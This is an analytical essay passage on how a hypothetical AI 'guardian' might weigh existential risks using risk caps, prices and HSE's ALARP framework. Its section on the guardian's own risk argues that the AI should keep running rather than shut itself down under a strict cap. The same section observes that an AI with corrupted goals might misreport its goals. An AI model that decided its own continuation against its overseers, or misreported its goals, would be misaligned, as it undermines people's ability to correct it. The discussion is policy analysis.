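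A guardian could likewise add together the risks of all projects that serve the same purpose or could fail for the same reason, whoever submits them. Some dangerous combinations would still be hard to spot. A machine that prints DNA and a program that designs viruses might each carry a risk of 1 in 10 million, but together allow almost anyone to start a pandemic. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* requires designers of high-hazard plants to consider the facility as a whole because joining separately designed systems may increase the risk. The guardian should therefore judge the virus program on the assumption that the printers exist. If the program came first, the guardian would have to judge the printers in the same way, so whoever applied second would bear most of the burden.

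If the guardian puts a price on risk, splitting a project into smaller ones ordinarily doesn't reduce the total charge. Ten projects that each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 are charged the same in total as one project with a risk of 1 in 100,000. This is a good reason to use a price for individual decisions even if a cap limits the total risk.

### When the world is already over the limit

If the cap of one in a million covers the world's entire annual risk, the guardian in the example starts out a hundred times over it. The program that Ono and colleagues wrote for spacecraft first finds the lowest risk that any plan could achieve. If that exceeds the cap, the program returns "Infeasible" and stops. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) assumes that at least one plan can meet the limit. Mission controllers can send an "Infeasible" result back to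 the engineers, but a guardian still has to do something while no plan meets the cap.

The guardian could refuse every project until the total risk fell below the cap. It would then refuse the vaccine because of unrelated dangers and refuse C because of its launch risk, so the total might never fall. Or it could ignore the background risk and limit only the risk it adds, as in the table. The vaccine would go ahead, but the rule wouldn't require the guardian to reduce the much larger existing risk.

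Aviation suggests treating the cap as a target to work towards. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours when regulators set the target at fewer than one. (EASA gives a better record.) Airlines were allowed to keep flying while the average was still above the target.

A guardian could adopt a similar rule. While the world remains over the limit, it could approve any set of projects that together lower cumulative risk over a stated period. The vaccine would have to be paired with a project that lowered risk by more than one in a million, which is only 1% of one year's background risk. C would lower risk by 99 in a million every year, so if the stated period were well over a century, the guardian could approve C alone or together with many such vaccines.

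### The guardian's own risk

Like the guardian, Project C is a powerful AI that might destroy humanity when it starts up but otherwise protects people from nearly everything. An annual risk cap of one in a million would forbid C, and it would also have forbidden building any guardian with a 1% launch risk.

The guardian could itself malfunction, or a small group could seize control of it. Suppose it cuts all other risks to one in a million a year but has a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The total annual risk is then 1.1 in 100,000, which is 11 times the cap. A guardian that obeyed the cap literally might switch itself off, which would return the risk to 1 in 10,000. A minimizer would keep running, because humanity is about nine times safer with it than without it. It should shut down only if its own annual risk rose above 9.9 in 100,000, the amount of other risk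 it removes.

Leaving the guardian's own risk out of the total would be worse. Each new camera network or robot army would reduce the danger from everyone else, and would seem to have no downside because the added danger from the guardian didn't count. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* has a principle that would prevent this. If a safety measure transfers risk to other people, that added risk must be weighed against the measure's benefits. If a surveillance system lowers the risk from terrorism by two in a million but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship by three in a million, the guardian shouldn't build it.

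The guardian is badly placed to estimate the second figure, because an AI with corrupted goals might report that its goals were fine. Outsiders would have to test the guardian and set the figure themselves, and be able to raise it after a near miss.

Lasting stagnation creates a similar problem, because the guardian's refusals could cause it. A strict minimizer should approve the vaccine after all if refusing it had more than a 1 in a million chance of making a ban on new technology permanent. But nobody can estimate that chance, so it would be more practical to make each ban expire after a fixed period unless people voted to renew it.

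Approving C could also lead to stagnation. If there were a 1% chance that its defence system would become the basis of a permanent tyranny, in addition to the 1% chance of extinction, C would take 203 years instead of 102 to offset its risk.

### An ALARP-style compromise

HSE's framework combines a cap with a price, because the ALARP duty trades risk against cost only between an upper limit and a negligible level. This test uses HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE's negligible level of one in a million would permit the vaccine, with its 8,000 expected deaths, before anyone had tried to make it safer, so the test uses one in a billion instead.

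Project A's risk is below the negligible level, so the guardian approves it at once. The guardian would still need a cap on the total risk from such projects.

The vaccine falls in the middle zone. Suppose it will save its 10 million people over 20 years, or 500,000 a year, and further checks could remove nine-tenths of its risk. The checks would save, on average, 7,200 lives among people now alive. An ordinary cost-benefit test would allow a delay of about five days, after which the delay would lose more lives than the checks saved. If the guardian instead used the ten-to-one ratio of costs to benefits that HSE once suggested for high risks, it would allow about 53 days. Unlike a guardian with only a cap, it would have a reason to make the vaccine safer even though the vaccine was already within the limit.

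But if the guardian counted 10^16 future lives, the same checks would save 9 billion lives on average and justify any delay, however long. In the middle zone, the guardian still has to decide how much weight to give extinction, and people with different views of future generations would choose very different weights. The compromise helps by limiting their disagreement to projects between the two levels.

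C fails this test, as it failed the annual cap, because its launch risk is a hundred times the upper limit. The guardian could avoid this result by applying the limit to the net change in risk over a longer period. Over 1,000 years, C passes easily, and the guardian then has to make the launch as safe as reasonably practicable.

Here the duty to err on the side of safety can make extinction more likely. Each year that C waits, humanity bears about 1 in 10,000 of extra background risk. If research cut the launch risk from 1% to 0.999% in that year, it would remove only 1 in 100,000. A guardian that applied the factor of ten would still consider that a reasonable precaution and keep waiting. The factor should therefore apply only to money and the other ordinary sacrifices a precaution requires. When a precaution itself adds existential risk, the guardian should use Binder's rule, under which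 C waits only while research lowers the launch risk by more than about 1% of its current level each year.
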